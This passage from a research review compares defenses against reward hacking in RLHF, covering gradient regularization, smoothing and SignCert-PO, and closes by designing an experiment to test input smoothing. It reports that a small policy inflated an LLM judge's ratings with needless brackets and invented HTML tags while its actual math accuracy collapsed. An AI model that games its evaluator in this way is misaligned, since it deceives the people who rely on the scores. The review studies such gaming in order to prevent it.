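where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) and K is larger than Lδ. If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and a tenth of the pairs are this steep, the excess loss is at least 0.02. The bound works in one direction only. Steep differences between similar answers prove that the reward model is wrong, but a lack of them does not prove that it is right.

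This argument uses randomized smoothing as an intermediate step. The proof assumes a policy that picks an answer and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, so its average reward is a smoothed reward. Ackermann and colleagues bound the slope of this smoothed reward, then use the assumed smoothness of the original reward to bound the original's slope too. A language model chooses words rather than adding Gaussian noise, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance between answers is hard to define for text. They suggest measuring distance between the model's internal representations, which might reflect meaning. They also note that in mathematics perhaps only one answer in a specific format deserves a reward, so quality would not change gradually.

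Their first experiments tested reference resets without the penalty. A reset replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy, in this case every 200 steps. In theory, k rounds of training with resets lead to the same ideal policy as a single run with the KL penalty divided by k. In practice, the reward model gave similar scores to policies trained in the two ways, but the gold model gave clearly higher scores to the one trained with resets. On TL;DR, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2 to 78.1 percent and that of Pythia 2.8B from 68.5 to 76.4 percent, but made almost no difference for Qwen 1.5B.

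Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatness. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, the sharpness of the reward and the reward model's loss also fell. But these quantities could move together even if flatness did not cause the accuracy. A gradually weakening KL penalty was a useful control because it has the same ideal policy as resets do. It improved on a constant penalty but did not match the resets.

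On TL;DR, the apparent benefit of a defense also depends heavily on the baseline. With the same gold model and a policy of the same size, ordinary training with a KL penalty reached 62.2 percent in this study and 21.0 percent in the SignCert-PO study. The amount of preference data probably explains much of the difference, since this study used about 278,000 pairs and the other used 116,000. When Ono and colleagues used five times as much data, their ordinary training reached 63 percent, about the same improvement as SignCert-PO gave with the smaller dataset.

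Gradient regularization did well on AlpacaFarm, where the researchers tuned the strength of each method separately and stopped training at the best point. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 44.2 percent without regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 59.2 percent with gradient regularization. For the two smaller policies, the advantage over the KL penalty was less than 2 percentage points.

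The largest effects come from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The judge, a small language model, saw the correct solution and rated each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of test problems that the trained policies solved. The last column is for policies whose answers a program checked exactly.

| Training method | 0.5B policy, model as judge | 1.5B policy, model as judge | 1.5B policy, exact check |
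|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularization, the judge's ratings rose sharply while the policies' accuracy fell. The 0.5B policy had learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew just as the hacking began, so a sudden increase could serve as a warning. Gradient regularization kept the policies accurate, but the 1.5B policy's accuracy was still 8 points lower than with the exact check.

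The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than these numbers suggest. The results for the 1.5B policy come from single runs. In the math experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used settings from their earlier work without tuning the strength of either penalty. They also tried two learning rates with gradient regularization but apparently only one with the KL penalty. Gradient regularization helped slightly even when a program checked the answers, so part of its benefit does not come from preventing the policy from fooling a judge.

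Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor peaks in the reward that are flat but wrong. It could then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and knew of no rewards with such peaks. However, a reward that favors lists could have one. Once every answer contains a list, small changes to the policy's parameters no longer affect that part of the reward, so the gradient penalty does not discourage lists.

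These results support the idea that steep rewards are often wrong, which is the main reason to expect smoothing to help. But, as with Kim and Sim's weight perturbation, a small change in the policy's parameters leads only to outputs that a policy would produce, whereas deleting random words or shifting embeddings can create inputs that no policy would produce. Input noise seems like it could stop the brackets and tags from fooling the judge, for example if a program randomly changed the formatting before the judge saw it, but Ackermann and colleagues did not try this.

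### Larger models, longer training and better judges

The largest policy in either study was a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family released in 2023. SignCert-PO's advantage over ordinary training on TL;DR shrank from 39 points for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to 8 for the 2.8-billion one and 2 for the largest, in a single run. Ono and colleagues found that smaller reward models lose accuracy faster during training. The advantage might therefore return if larger models were trained for longer, but nobody has tested this.

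The policies also had little opportunity to find elaborate exploits, because Ono and colleagues trained for 500 to 2,000 steps and limited answers to 53 or 63 tokens. By contrast, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies for clinical counseling and creative writing, including conversations with several turns. The reward model's score rose continuously, while results on external tests eventually declined. Habits that the reward model scored highly spread to most answers. They also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before answering, although the reward model did not score that reasoning.

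Their remedy uses a language model to periodically read the policy's answers, describe unwanted habits and write a penalty for each. Another model then applies the penalties to every answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results on the external tests. Habits that spread to most answers are probably broad errors, so input smoothing may help least when training is long.

The main GSM8K experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, but judges in practice are often much larger. Ackermann and colleagues also tried judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters. A 0.5B policy trained with gradient regularization and the smallest judge did about as well as one trained without regularization and the largest judge. The two runs took 84 and 88 minutes. Smoothing multiplies the number of judge runs, so it would have to do at least as well as simply using a better judge.

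### How to test smoothing directly

A direct test could start with the summarization task from both studies, since ordinary training with a small reward model collapses there within hours. One group of policies would train on scores averaged over, say, 20 noisy copies of each summary. Embedding noise and paraphrases would be better than deleting 90 percent of the tokens, which would leave about five tokens of a 53-token summary. The reward model would also train on noisy text, because networks trained only on clean inputs do badly on noisy ones.

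If these policies turned out better, averaging would not be the only possible reason. Each control in the table would test another explanation.

| Reward for the control group | Other explanation for an improvement |
|---|---|
| Original scores between 0 and 1 | Limiting the range of the reward |
| Clean text scored by the reward model trained on noisy text | Training on noisy text |
| Original scores plus random noise of equal variance | Randomness in the updates |
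| Average score of 20 different reward models | Averaging of any kind |
| Score from one reward model 20 times as large | More computation |

Fu and colleagues attribute the stability of their shaped reward to its limited range, so the smoothed reward should have the same limits as the controls. The control with noisy scores is necessary because Wei and colleagues found that random noise can speed up training even when the input isn't smoothed. The ensemble requires as many reward model runs as smoothing. The large reward model requires fewer runs but roughly the same computation. It would be a demanding comparison because Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resist optimization better.

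The experiment must also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the initial policy. Suppose smoothing multiplies every difference in score by 0.4 and changes nothing else. Training on the smoothed reward with a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 then has the same optimal policy as training on the original reward with τ = 0.25. The smoothed run would look safer at the same τ, but only because its policy had moved less from the initial one. Researchers should train every group at several values of τ and plot true quality against KL divergence. Smoothing would be useful if its curve lay above the others, but redundant if its curve matched the one for the original reward.

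To find out which kinds of mistakes smoothing removes, the researchers could plant some preference pairs that favor an arbitrary short phrase and others that favor hedging throughout an answer, as Viswanathan and colleagues did. They could then measure how often each trained policy uses the phrase and how much it hedges. If the skeptics are right, smoothing should reduce the use of the phrase but not the hedging. Even the phrase might persist if the policy learned to repeat it often enough to survive the noise.

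The researchers should use the gold model only for the final comparison and choose the noise level another way, for example by checking how well the smoothed reward predicts human preferences on new pairs of answers. People should also rate some of the answers, in case the gold model shares the reward model's errors. Training should continue well past the point where ordinary training starts to fail. A separate policy trained specifically to find overrated answers would help distinguish a reward that is hard to exploit from one that ordinary training merely failed to exploit.

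If win rates vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is typical of the SignCert-PO results, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference takes about ten runs per group. Testing six groups at three KL penalties would then take 180 runs. At the speed Ono and colleagues report for Pythia 1B, each run of 2,000 steps would take about four hours on eight GPUs, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours in all, not counting the extra scoring. A second round could use long answers and a large judge on problems with known solutions, where researchers can measure true quality without a gold model.
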